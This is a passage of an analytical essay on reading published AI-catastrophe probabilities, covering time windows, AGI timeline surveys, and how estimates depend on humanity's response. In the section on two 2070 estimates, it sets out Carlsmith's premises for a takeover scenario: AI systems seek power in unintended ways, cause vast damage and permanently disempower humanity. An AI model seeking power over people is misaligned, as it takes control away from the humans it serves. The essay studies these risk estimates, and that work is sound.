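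The same method converts a rolling window into a fixed one. Ord's one in six over the 100 years from 2020 becomes 13.6% by 2100, and his 10% for AI becomes 8.1%. So McAleese's change of window matters less than many differences in how the outcome is defined, at least if the hazard is constant.

That assumption is reasonable for natural disasters. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that nature has changed little in 10,000 years, and that humanity has survived all 100 of those centuries. If an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, Laplace's rule of succession estimates its chance in the next trial as $1/(n+2)$. For 100 centuries, this gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the next century. ARCHES calls the calculation naive and treats 1% as an upper limit. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries, which lowers the estimate to about 0.05%. Ord's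 figure for all natural risks is lower still, at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

A constant hazard can't represent an estimate with no time limit, because any constant hazard above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. A person who gives 5% to AI *ever* causing extinction must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero. The 5% is an upper bound on their estimate for any given date, but you can't tell from it how much of the risk comes before 2050 or 2100.

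### If the risk comes with a technology

McAleese, following Bostrom, distinguishes *state risks* from *step risks*. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. Asteroid strikes are an example, as is nuclear war while countries keep large arsenals. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. In McAleese's account, total risk would jump at that point and then probably stop rising, because either the catastrophe would have happened or a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes.

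For a step risk, the date of a catastrophe depends mostly on the date of the technology. If catastrophe follows soon after AGI or not at all, and can't come any other way, then

$$P(\text{catastrophe by } T) = P(\text{AGI by } T) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{AGI})$$

Recent figures for the first factor come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey of its standing panel in April and May 2026. The question was whether, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here meant a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the experts'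 medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. (Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047 as the middle year.)

On these figures, AGI has roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, which is half of the 80%. The table adds an invented 10% risk of catastrophe given AGI. The last column keeps the same 8% risk of catastrophe by 2100 but assumes a constant hazard from 2026.

| By | AGI agreed to exist | Catastrophe, if it comes with AGI | Catastrophe, at a constant hazard |
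|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 2050 | 40% | 4% | 2.7% |
| 2065 | 60% | 6% | 4.3% |
| 2100 | 80% | 8% | 8% |

Someone who knew only the 8% and used the constant-hazard formula would get a risk by 2050 that is a third too low. When applied to the 4% by 2050, the formula overstates the risk by 2100, giving nearly 12%, because it assumes that the yearly risk stays the same after most of the chance of AGI's arrival has passed.

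The 40% is only an approximation, because it multiplies two group medians that may come from different people. For example, three experts might give AGI a 95%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 90%, 30% and 50% chance of arriving before 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own probabilities for 2050 are about 86%, 24% and 10%, with a median of 24%. The correct method is to multiply each person's answers first and then take the median, which requires the individual responses.

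The panel was also forecasting what its members would agree on, which differs slightly from whether AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another question put to the same panel, which asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been rapid. A forecast of other people's opinions can differ from a forecast of progress. Panelists could take years to agree that AGI exists, and if catastrophe followed its arrival quickly enough, they would all be dead before they could vote.

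The definition of AGI can matter even more. In the XPT of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. That survey defined AGI strictly, as AI that is a cheap and full substitute for human labour or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The risk given AGI has to refer to the same kind of AGI as the chance of its arrival. A person who thinks only very capable systems could take over should not multiply the risk from those systems by the chance that a weaker system arrives.

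### Does catastrophe follow soon after AGI?

The same follow-up survey allows a rough check on the formula's other assumptions. Respondents assumed that AGI had arisen by 2070, then estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The AI experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, as expected if the danger comes soon after AGI. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3%. On their numbers, two thirds of the risk comes at least 30 years after AGI arrives, so a calculation that assigned all of it to the years before 2100 would make the estimate for 2100 three times too high.

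We can also multiply each group's chance of AGI by 2070 by its chance of extinction given AGI, and compare the result with the estimate of AI extinction by 2100 that the people who took the survey had given in the tournament:

| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | Product | AI extinction by 2100, as estimated directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 13% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.225% |
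| AI experts | 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 2% |

In both groups, the product is about 60% of the direct estimate. The other 40% could come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, or from AI that is dangerous without being AGI. Both products are again calculated from medians, and there were only about two dozen AI experts.

Another problem is that the question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause. Hadshar concludes that assuming AGI more than quadruples the superforecasters' estimate of AI-caused extinction, from 0.225% to 1%. This is right only if the superforecasters took the question to be about AI. If they answered it literally, assuming AGI may have barely changed their estimates, since their median for extinction by 2100 from all causes, without that assumption, was also 1%.

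Even if catastrophe follows AGI within a decade or so, the delay matters when the end date falls in the middle of the period when AGI is likely to arrive. Suppose the risk is again an invented 10%, but catastrophe could come up to eleven years after AGI. AGI that arrives in 2045 might then lead to a catastrophe in 2055, too late to count toward the risk by 2050. The full eleven years will have passed by 2050 only if AGI arrives by 2039, so the risk by 2050 is between 2% and 4%. The same reasoning applies to estimates like Christiano's, whose time window starts at an event. Converting such an estimate to a risk by a given date requires the chance that the event happens early enough for the window to close by then.

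The risk given AGI may also depend on when AGI arrives. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence created immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. He calls these figures very uncertain, but the direction is plausible, and it puts more of the risk in earlier years even when the total stays the same. Suppose AGI carries a 15% risk if it arrives by 2050 and a 5% risk if it arrives later. With the panel's arrival dates, this gives 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% by 2050, plus 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% afterwards. The total by 2100 is still 8% and the average risk given AGI 10%, but three quarters of the risk now comes before 2050 instead of half.

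### Two estimates that use 2070

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power over humans. He reached it through six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Hadshar lists his values for the first four:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at some powerful tasks, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power works in the real world (65%). Carlsmith calls these APS systems.
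2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

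The first four probabilities multiply to about 13.5%, so the last two must multiply to a little under 40% to produce 5%. All of this has to happen by 2070. If AIs were deployed in 2068 and took control in 2073, the catastrophe would fall outside Carlsmith's estimate.

He chose 2070 to keep vividly in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. His main arguments don't depend on that date, but his 5% estimate does, because its first premise is a forecast of when the technology arrives. Dividing 5% by the 65% he assigns to that premise gives a risk of about 8%, conditional on APS systems being feasible by 2070.

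In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Expecting APS systems sooner can't explain the whole increase, because even if he had become certain that they would be feasible by 2070, his estimate would have reached only 8% with his other values unchanged. He must also have raised his probability for at least one of the later steps.

The Future Fund instead set a date for the arrival of AGI, with no deadline for the catastrophe. For its 2022 essay contest, it published a 15% probability that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humans will lose control of it and, as a result, die out or lose much of their future potential. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate to 7% or 35%. Open Philanthropy, another funder, later ran a successor contest that also assumed AGI by 2070 and set no date for the catastrophe.

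To convert the 15%, Hadshar used the Future Fund's two other forecasts, a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If the probability rises in a straight line, it reaches about 39% in 2070, and 0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 5.8%. Hadshar labels this as risk by 2070, but it is the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070, whenever the catastrophe comes. If catastrophe comes ten years after AGI arrives, only AGI that arrives by 2060 can cause one by 2070. The chance of AGI by 2060 is about 32% on the same line, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2070 to about 4.8%.

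Carlsmith's original 5% and the Future Fund's 15% imply almost the same probability of catastrophe by 2070, because the 15% assumes that AGI arrives. The Future Fund gave AGI a 39% chance of arriving by then, which makes its overall estimate about 6%. Carlsmith thought arrival more likely but less dangerous, giving APS systems a 65% chance of arriving by 2070 and putting the risk after arrival at 8%. Part of the difference in the arrival estimates may come from the definitions, since an APS system has to beat humans only at some tasks. Carlsmith later raised the 5% to more than 10%, so the estimates no longer match for 2070.

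Some estimates assume that no other disaster comes first. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* quoted a 25% estimate of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". Multiplying this estimate by the chance that no such catastrophe happens first removes the condition. Even if that chance were only 90%, the result would be 22.5%, so the condition explains very little of the difference between this estimate and the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%, which is also for a different outcome, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100.

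### How an estimate should change as years pass

If no catastrophe occurs, an estimate for a fixed end date should usually fall over time, because less time remains. Assuming a constant hazard, Ord's one in six risk up to 2120 would drop to 8.7% by 2070 and to 1.8% by 2110. An estimate for "the next 100 years" would stay at one in six, because its end date keeps moving. In 2070, two people with identical beliefs could therefore report numbers that differ by almost a factor of two, if one used the fixed date and the other used the next 100 years.

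A step risk behaves differently. Consider the panel's arrival dates and the 10% risk once more, and imagine that it is 2050. If AGI has not arrived, its chance of arriving before 2100 is the remaining 40% divided by the 60% chance that it would be late, which is about 67%. The risk by 2100 is then 6.7%, down only slightly from the original 8%. If AGI has just arrived, the risk goes up to 10%. If it arrived some years ago and nothing terrible followed, the risk is close to zero. Someone who knew only that humanity had survived to 2050 would have to average over these cases:

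$$\frac{8\% - 4\%}{100\% - 4\%} \approx 4.2\%$$

So the mere fact of survival is a poor guide here compared with news about the technology.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction in which they will change their minds. This may seem to conflict with an estimate that people expect to fall every year. But the 8% is already an average of what will be believed in 2050. With probability 4% the catastrophe will have happened and the correct figure will be 100%, and with probability 96% it will be about 4.2%:

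$$0.04 \times 100\% + 0.96 \times 4.2\% \approx 8\%$$

A small drop in most futures balances a large rise in a few.

New evidence about AI has changed estimates far more than the passage of time has. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in a year, even though his window became shorter. Of the forecasters that the visualization follows, only one moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. By comparison, a 10% risk by 2100 estimated in 2022 would have fallen only to about 9.5% after four years without a catastrophe, assuming a constant hazard.

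The superforecasters' figures changed much more in those four years. In the follow-up survey for the XPT, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, while the 2026 panel's figures imply about 40% by 2047. If the risk given AGI stays at 10%, this change alone would raise the risk by 2070 from 1.3% to at least 4%. Some of the change comes from the definition, because the 2026 question left out physical work, and the membership of the two groups differed. Still, an old estimate may rest on a view of AI that its author has since given up, even if it has the same end date as a new one.

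### Do people take the window into account?

All of these conversions assume that respondents had the stated window in mind. The 2023 survey of AI researchers offers a direct test of this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that some respondents were asked about extinction or disempowerment with no time limit, and others were asked about it "within the next 100 years". The median was 5% for both versions. The mean was 16.2% without a limit and 14.4% with one.

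This looks like neglect of the window, but the respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lies in the next century, which would make sense for a step risk if they expected AGI by then. A modest change in belief also may not move the median, because many people answer such questions with round numbers like 1%, 5% or 10%.

People who answer for more than one window do seem to adjust their estimates. In the survey of 75 researchers about existential catastrophe due to AI, the medians were 10% for any time and 5% for the next 50 years, and the means were 23% and 12%. In the XPT, where each forecaster gave probabilities for several dates, the superforecasters' medians for extinction from natural causes were 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100. A constant hazard that matched the 2100 figure would give about 0.0004% by 2030 and 0.0015% by 2050, which is very close to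 their answers. Their median for AI extinction was nearly 4,000 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, as one would expect from people who thought dangerous AI was decades away. In a later collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics, the sceptics gave much higher probabilities for a thousand-year window, although that question also covered more outcomes.

But a shared questionnaire doesn't guarantee consistency. The survey after the XPT asked for the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world GDP in some year exceeding its previous record by more than 15%. It also asked, without that label, whether growth of this kind would occur by 2100. The probability for the later date can't be lower, yet in every group it was:

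| | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts | 15% | 5% |

This pattern means that some respondents contradicted themselves. If the same people answer both questions and each gives the later date at least as high a probability, the median for the later date must be at least as high too. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made them think about AI, while the plain question made them think about economic history, in which growth of 15% a year has no precedent.

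The conversion formulas don't work if survey respondents paid no attention to "within the next 100 years", because their 5% isn't a 100-year estimate that can be scaled down to 50 years. The formulas are safest with people who, like Carlsmith, show how they used the date in their calculation, or who have answered for several dates at once.

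## What the number assumes about humanity's response

Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years is partly a forecast of what people will do about the danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), he writes that he has allowed for substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. Other writers on future risks often assume *business as usual*, meaning that concern and resources stay at today's level. Ord says this assumption would have made his estimates substantially higher and overstated the chance of an actual catastrophe. He compares humanity to a Russian roulette player who was going to play with two bullets in the revolver, but whom he expects to remove one before pulling the trigger.

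In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord gave a business-as-usual estimate of one in three, equivalent to two bullets in six chambers. He said humanity could basically remove both bullets with a really serious effort. He expects some effort because the two largest risks on his list, AI and engineered pandemics, come from technologies that need time to mature. As they do, he thinks people will see signs of their power that are impossible to ignore, including near misses.

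The one-in-three estimate covers all causes, so it doesn't give Ord's business-as-usual figure for AI alone. Without the efforts he expects, his 10% for AI would stay at 10% if those efforts were all aimed at pandemics, and would rise to a little under 30% if they were all aimed at AI. Doubling the AI figure to 20% because the total doubles would be a guess.

Ord's 10% is an average that includes futures in which people do very little to reduce the risk. McAleese instead describes it as conditional on humanity investing significant effort in reducing the risk. If effort reduces the risk at all, Ord's estimate given significant effort must be below 10%.

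Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a similar set of numbers in an online discussion. He estimated existential risk from misaligned AI only, under different assumptions about what *longtermists* do. Longtermists are people who give great moral weight to the long-run future and therefore work on risks like this one.

| What longtermists do | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10 |
| What he expects | 1 in 20 |
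| Much more than he expects | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 |
| Something very successful | 1 in 1,000 |

Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10, and said that all the others were anchored on the 1 in 10. In the same discussion he said he had become more pessimistic about futures where AI abilities jump suddenly. He thought this might raise the first row from 10% to about 15% and the second from 5% to about 9%.

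The last two rows are far apart because the third is about effort and the fourth is about success. Shah doubted that much more work by longtermists would lead everyone else to do much more, and he expected diminishing returns to research. So a lot more effort removes only one or two percentage points of risk, although success would remove nearly all of it.

### The sum over responses

An estimate that counts in the expected response is a weighted average over all the ways humanity might respond:

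$$P(C) = \sum_i P(R_i) \times P(C \mid R_i)$$

Here $C$ is the catastrophe and $R_1$, $R_2$ and so on are the possible responses, defined so that exactly one of them happens. Each term multiplies the chance of a response by the chance of catastrophe given that response.

Suppose Lena and Tomas agree that the risk is 2% if humanity responds strongly and 20% if it responds weakly. Lena gives a strong response an 80% chance, and Tomas gives it 20%. Their totals are:

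$$\text{Lena: } 0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\%$$

$$\text{Tomas: } 0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 16.4\%$$

Tomas's number is nearly three times Lena's because they disagree about politics. They agree completely about how dangerous the technology is, but if they exchanged only their totals, they would probably argue about the technology.

The average can hide the opposite disagreement too. Farid thinks the risk is 10% whatever anyone does. Grace thinks it is 1% with a strong response and 19% with a weak one, and considers the two equally likely. Both therefore estimate 10%, but Farid has no reason to support efforts to reduce the risk, while Grace thinks such efforts could remove almost all of it.

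Even Ord's revolver analogy doesn't fully specify what he assumes about humanity's response. If he is sure that humanity will remove exactly one of the two bullets, the risk is one in six. It is also one in six if he thinks humanity is equally likely to remove both bullets or neither, but then the risk would be either zero or one in three once the response was known.

A recent proposal provides actual estimates for the sum. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Its proposal, called Plan A, centres on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI development jointly. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's writers put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance of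 total catastrophe even under Plan A at roughly 15%.

These figures supply one term of the sum, between 0.05 × 15% = 0.75% and 0.20 × 15% = 3%. The rest depends on the risk under every other response. If that risk were 50%, a number chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 48% if Plan A had a 5% chance of happening and 43% if it had a 20% chance. Whether Plan A happens would change the risk by 35 percentage points, but a fourfold change in its probability changes the total by only about five. A reader who saw only the total could not tell that Plan A is much safer than the other responses.

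A person's overall estimate of catastrophe can also change without any news about the technology. In a podcast about the proposal, Kokotajlo told Lawfare why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. Any such change should shift his overall estimate too.

Some of the best arguments about the overall probability are about how humanity is likely to respond. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Nielsen (2025) considers what he calls the best sceptical reply to a scenario in which a cult uses superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus. The sceptic accepts that the virus is possible, but expects humanity to stop the plot by controlling synthesis equipment, screening genetic sequences and using the police and intelligence agencies, with AI to help them. Nielsen agrees that societies have usually coped this way, allowing innovation and dealing with problems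 as they arise. Asbestos and leaded petrol are failures of this approach, but he thinks there are thousands of successes for each failure.

He worries that a sudden technological jump may not give institutions enough time to adapt. Even people with technical training can fail to foresee such a jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Ord's optimism also depends on the danger becoming visible early enough, because people can't learn from a near miss if the first serious failure is itself the catastrophe. So someone who expects AI to advance gradually should usually give a good response a higher probability than someone who expects a jump, even if both think a bad response would be equally deadly.

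### What counts as business as usual?

The sum assumes that we know what each response is. In practice, people often condition on phrases such as "business as usual" or "if we take it seriously", which don't name any definite amount of effort. At least four assumptions pass for a world without a special response:

- Concern and resources stay at today's level. This is Ord's definition.
- Longtermists do nothing and everyone else responds as they otherwise would. This is Shah's condition.
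- Nobody makes any effort to align AI. McAleese uses "business as usual" in this sense when he says that the risk would probably be far higher than 10%.
- Someone builds superintelligence soon, using today's techniques. A participant in an online discussion of p(doom) suggested asking for this estimate separately from the overall one.

Ord and Shah both halve the risk when they move from their first assumption to the response they expect, but this agreement means little because their first assumptions differ. Ord assumes that everybody's effort stays at its present level. Shah leaves out only longtermists and lets governments, companies and other researchers react to the danger, and he expects a lot from them. He thinks a decision as important as building powerful AI attracts many people with different perspectives, who raise most of the relevant concerns and are fairly averse to risk. In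 his view, longtermists are just one of the groups asking for more care.

The fourth assumption drew an objection that applies to the others as well. Developers will have different techniques by the time they can build superintelligence, so a risk estimate that assumes today's techniques may be far too high as a forecast. The objector expected listeners to mistake one for the other again and again. (The word "unimpeded" in the question put to the Harvard audience raises a similar problem.)

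Even Ord's definition is hard to apply over a century. "Today's level" could mean the same budget each year, the same share of a growing economy or the same rate of growth. If spending on safety doubles every five years, keeping that growth rate would make annual spending after 20 years 16 times as high as keeping the budget constant. The baseline also changes over time, because business as usual in 2026 includes whatever effort people have added since 2020. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such assumptions leave it unclear "what you're even talking about", whereas a probability is normally just a best guess at how likely something is to happen. Shah recalled that when they spoke in person, Ord nevertheless liked the condition "without action from longtermists".

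An estimate for a named plan, such as Plan A, specifies the assumed response much more precisely than an estimate for "taking AI seriously" does. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, lists five responses that the plan's authors describe: an agreed slowdown with China (A), sabotaging rival projects to gain time (B), using up an existing lead (C), racing to superintelligence (D), and shutting development down (S). However, a plan becomes less likely to happen exactly as described when it is specified in more detail, and more of the total then depends on responses that nobody has described. This is presumably why the plan's authors gave their 5–20% to Plan A "or something like it".

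One response can also lead to another. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown, which he gives a real chance of succeeding. His estimate of the probability of catastrophe should therefore be lower if humanity adopts Plan A than if humanity adopts Plan A and sticks to it. These conditions sound so similar that an interviewer could easily ask about one and get an estimate for the other.

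### When a strong response is a bad sign

Humanity is more likely to respond strongly if the danger turns out to be great. A strong response can therefore go along with a higher chance of catastrophe, and it is easy to conclude wrongly that the response raises the risk. Similarly, houses with fire engines outside are more likely to burn down than houses without them, because fire engines are sent to houses that are already on fire.

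Suppose a technology has an even chance of being very dangerous or fairly safe. If it is very dangerous, people see frightening incidents, and there is an 80% chance of a strong response. If it is fairly safe, the chance of a strong response is only 20%. The risk of catastrophe is:

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous technology | 10% | 30% |
| Fairly safe technology | 1% | 2% |

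A strong response at least halves the risk in both rows. But suppose we learn only that humanity has responded strongly. By Bayes' rule, there is then an 80% chance that the technology is very dangerous, and the risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. If we learn instead that the response was weak, the technology is probably fairly safe, and the risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. Catastrophe is therefore more likely given a strong response than a weak one, even though a strong response reduces the risk in both rows.

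These are *evidential* estimates, which give the risk once we learn what the response was. A government deciding how to respond needs *causal* estimates, which give the risk if it brings a response about. Its choice doesn't change the even odds that the technology is very dangerous, so the risk is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% if it ensures a strong response, and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16% if it ensures a weak one. Statisticians often write the evidential estimate as $P(C \mid R)$ and, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the causal one as $P(C \mid \text{do}(R))$.

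Summing over responses to get an overall estimate requires evidential probabilities, which here are 8.2% given a strong response and 7.6% given a weak one. The two responses are equally likely, so the total is 0.5 × 8.2% + 0.5 × 7.6% = 7.9%. Using the causal figures instead would give about 10.8%, which is wrong because strong responses tend to come when people need them most. A forecaster could therefore correctly report 8.2% and 7.6% as the two parts of an overall estimate, but an official who read them as advice would wrongly conclude that doing less is safer.

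Ord's account has this structure, since he expects near misses and visible dangers to prompt the response. But a strong response could instead be good news, because it might show that governments are competent and would probably handle the later stages well too.

Kokotajlo's 15% might be higher or lower than the risk that would follow if an ordinary government signed the Plan A agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which several alarming moments convince the US government that events are spiralling out of control, which suggests that the technology is dangerous. But the scenario also gives America extra foresight and has it make only good choices, while other countries behave as they normally would. To use the 15% as an estimate of what the agreement would achieve, we would have to know how Kokotajlo treated the circumstances that led to it.

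### Warnings that change what they forecast

A published estimate can affect humanity's response. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that prevents its own fulfilment a "suicidal prophecy", the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said that an estimate that accounts for whether people follow your advice "introduces its own challenges".

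Some simple invented numbers show what those challenges are. Suppose the risk is 18% if nobody issues a warning, and every percentage point in the published estimate $p$ prompts enough work to reduce the risk by 0.8 points:

$$\text{risk} = 18\% - 0.8p$$

Suppose the risk is 18% if nobody responds to forecasts, and people reduce it by 0.8 percentage points for each point in a forecaster's published estimate. If she publishes 18%, the risk falls to 3.6%. If she then corrects her estimate to 3.6%, people relax and the risk rises to about 15%. But if she publishes 10%, the risk falls by 8 points to 10%, so her estimate is right after people have reacted to it.

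Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster could in principle publish an election forecast that stays correct after voters have read it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made a similar argument that year about social predictions in general. Both results require the reaction to change smoothly as the forecast changes. If the reaction jumps, there may be no correct number to publish. Suppose governments ignore every estimate below 10% and act decisively on the rest, and the risk is 2% if they act and 18% if they don't. Every estimate of 10% or more then makes the risk 2%, and every lower estimate makes it 18%, so no estimate is correct. A forecaster who doesn't know exactly where the threshold is has an easier task, because the chance of action may then rise gradually with the number she publishes.

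She can avoid the problem by publishing both conditional estimates, 2% if governments act and 18% if they don't. Both numbers remain correct however readers respond, as long as their response doesn't change how well the action works.

Most estimates of catastrophe probably have little effect on humanity's response, since another p(doom) given on a podcast is unlikely to change what governments do. But some warnings reach the people whose conduct they forecast. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race to superintelligence.

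A warning can also make matters worse. Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, cited an example from *The Precipice* of how Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War was inspired by a treaty against such weapons. Its planners reasoned that any weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good to have. A government warned that a technology could give its owner control of the world might similarly try to develop it faster.

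A warning is hard to judge afterwards if it led people to prevent the danger. Nielsen notes that many people dismiss existential risk from AI because it reminds them of earlier panics, such as the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year changed to 2000. Programmers had spent years repairing old software by then, so we would expect a quiet New Year whether the danger had been imaginary or the repairs had worked. Business-as-usual estimates have the same problem, because once people respond, nobody can find out what would have happened if they hadn't.

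### Can an average over responses guide a decision?

In April 2020, Aird, writing as MichaelA, published *Database of existential risk estimates*, which collects all the estimates he could find and lists conditional ones on a separate sheet. A reader called ofer welcomed that sheet, saying one could argue that unconditional estimates aren't directly relevant to decisions.

Aird partly agreed. He thought the most useful estimates would come in pairs, such as the total risk if the effective altruism community does nothing about it and the total risk if a good share of its members devote their careers to reducing it. But he would still make different decisions if he learned that AI posed 100 times the risk of engineered pandemics, rather than the reverse. ofer replied that this knowledge would matter only because it would also change Aird's view of how large the risk from AI would be without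 further effort.

ofer then gave an example. Someone tells a stranger, "There's a 5% chance we'll all die due to X." This number already includes everything the stranger and the rest of humanity will do about X, so accepting it means accepting a 5% chance of death regardless. ofer wondered whether the stranger would do that or simply decide that the speaker was a crackpot. If the speaker says instead that there is a 10% chance *if humanity doesn't take X seriously*, the stranger might be more inclined to think about X.

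Aird answered that the speaker can explain that the 5% is a best guess about what will happen, and that the speaker and the stranger can help decide how much effort people make. The risk might be 1% with somewhat more effort than the speaker expects, and below 0.1% with as much as the speaker thinks is right. Aird also pointed out that ofer's alternative is incomplete, because a 10% risk if humanity doesn't take X seriously is compatible with a 10% risk if it does. ofer thought the real disagreement might be about how many people would talk themselves out of believing the unconditional number before anyone could explain it.

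Aird is right that an unconditional estimate contains useful information. A risk of one in a billion isn't worth spending much of a career on, because even a perfect response can't remove more risk than there is. But ofer is right about people who choose the response. Imagine that Tomas advises a head of government and tells her the risk is 16.4%. Most of that number comes from his belief that governments, including hers, will respond weakly. It would be odd for her to base a decision on a prediction of her own inaction. She needs his estimates of the risk under a strong response (2%) and a weak one (20%), or rather the causal versions of those estimates.

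In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) makes a related complaint about fatalism about technology. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* says, roughly, that there are cheap and simple technologies that would end humanity if people discovered them. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to treat the hypothesis as already true or false. He rejects the view that humanity will discover technologies in a nearly inevitable order, because people can invent only a tiny fraction of those that are possible. How vulnerable the world is therefore depends on the ideas and institutions that guide the search.

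The same charge applies to p(doom) when people treat it like a weather forecast. But an unconditional estimate does not imply that nothing can be done. Tomas thinks a strong response would reduce the risk from 16.4% to 2%, and he can consistently spend his life campaigning for one. Nobody can tell from a single number whether the person who gave it is a fatalist. Farid, who is a fatalist, and Grace, who thinks effort could remove nearly all the risk, both give 10%.

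### Asking which policy would be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considers the habit of giving p(doom) estimates unhelpful, though he is often assumed to have started it. He suggests that people who want to learn how others think the world works should ask them for the smallest policy they believe would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

Someone who answers this question with "no policy is needed" and someone who answers "an international ban on training larger models" tell us more about their views than they would by saying 5% and 60%. The answers may also reveal agreement. One participant in an online discussion of the proposal said that a dispute he had over free speech was going nowhere until he suggested specific mechanisms for social media, and then they quickly agreed on what to do. People with very different estimates of catastrophe could similarly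 support the same inspections of data centres.

But critics in the discussion found several problems with the question's wording. They asked whose policy it should be, since a UN treaty, an American regulation and a rule inside the leading AI companies are very different. They also objected that several measures might work only in combination. This is the easiest objection to answer, since a combination can itself count as a policy. The phrase "necessary and sufficient" is a more serious problem. If a treaty and a domestic ban would each be enough, then neither is necessary, and the question has no correct answer. One critic suggested asking for a minimal *sufficient* policy instead.

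"Prevent" is also a problem, because a policy reduces the chance of extinction without making it zero. A person might think one policy would leave a 10% risk and a stricter one would leave 1%. Unless the question gives a probability, respondents have to choose their own threshold for what counts as preventing extinction, and their answers mean different things. A defender replied that if someone asks how to fix a broken door, the useful answer is "replace the hinge", and it would be pedantic to insist that a new hinge only has some probability of working. Another participant thought that predicting the future was too unlike fixing a door. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, but people could have discussed which policies would best support peace.

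The objection about probabilities seems right for AI, where even the people who design policies expect them to fail fairly often. Kokotajlo helped write Plan A and still sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe if the world adopts it. If Yudkowsky's question is read strictly, Kokotajlo couldn't offer Plan A as an answer.

Other critics worried that the question ignores how a policy that reduces the risk from AI might increase other risks, for example by delaying technology that would protect against them. McAleese estimates that a year's delay removes one percentage point of AI risk and adds only 0.0001 points of natural risk, but the added risk from engineered pandemics and other human causes could be much larger. Someone more worried about pandemics than about AI might answer that the best AI policy is to do nothing, or even to speed up development.

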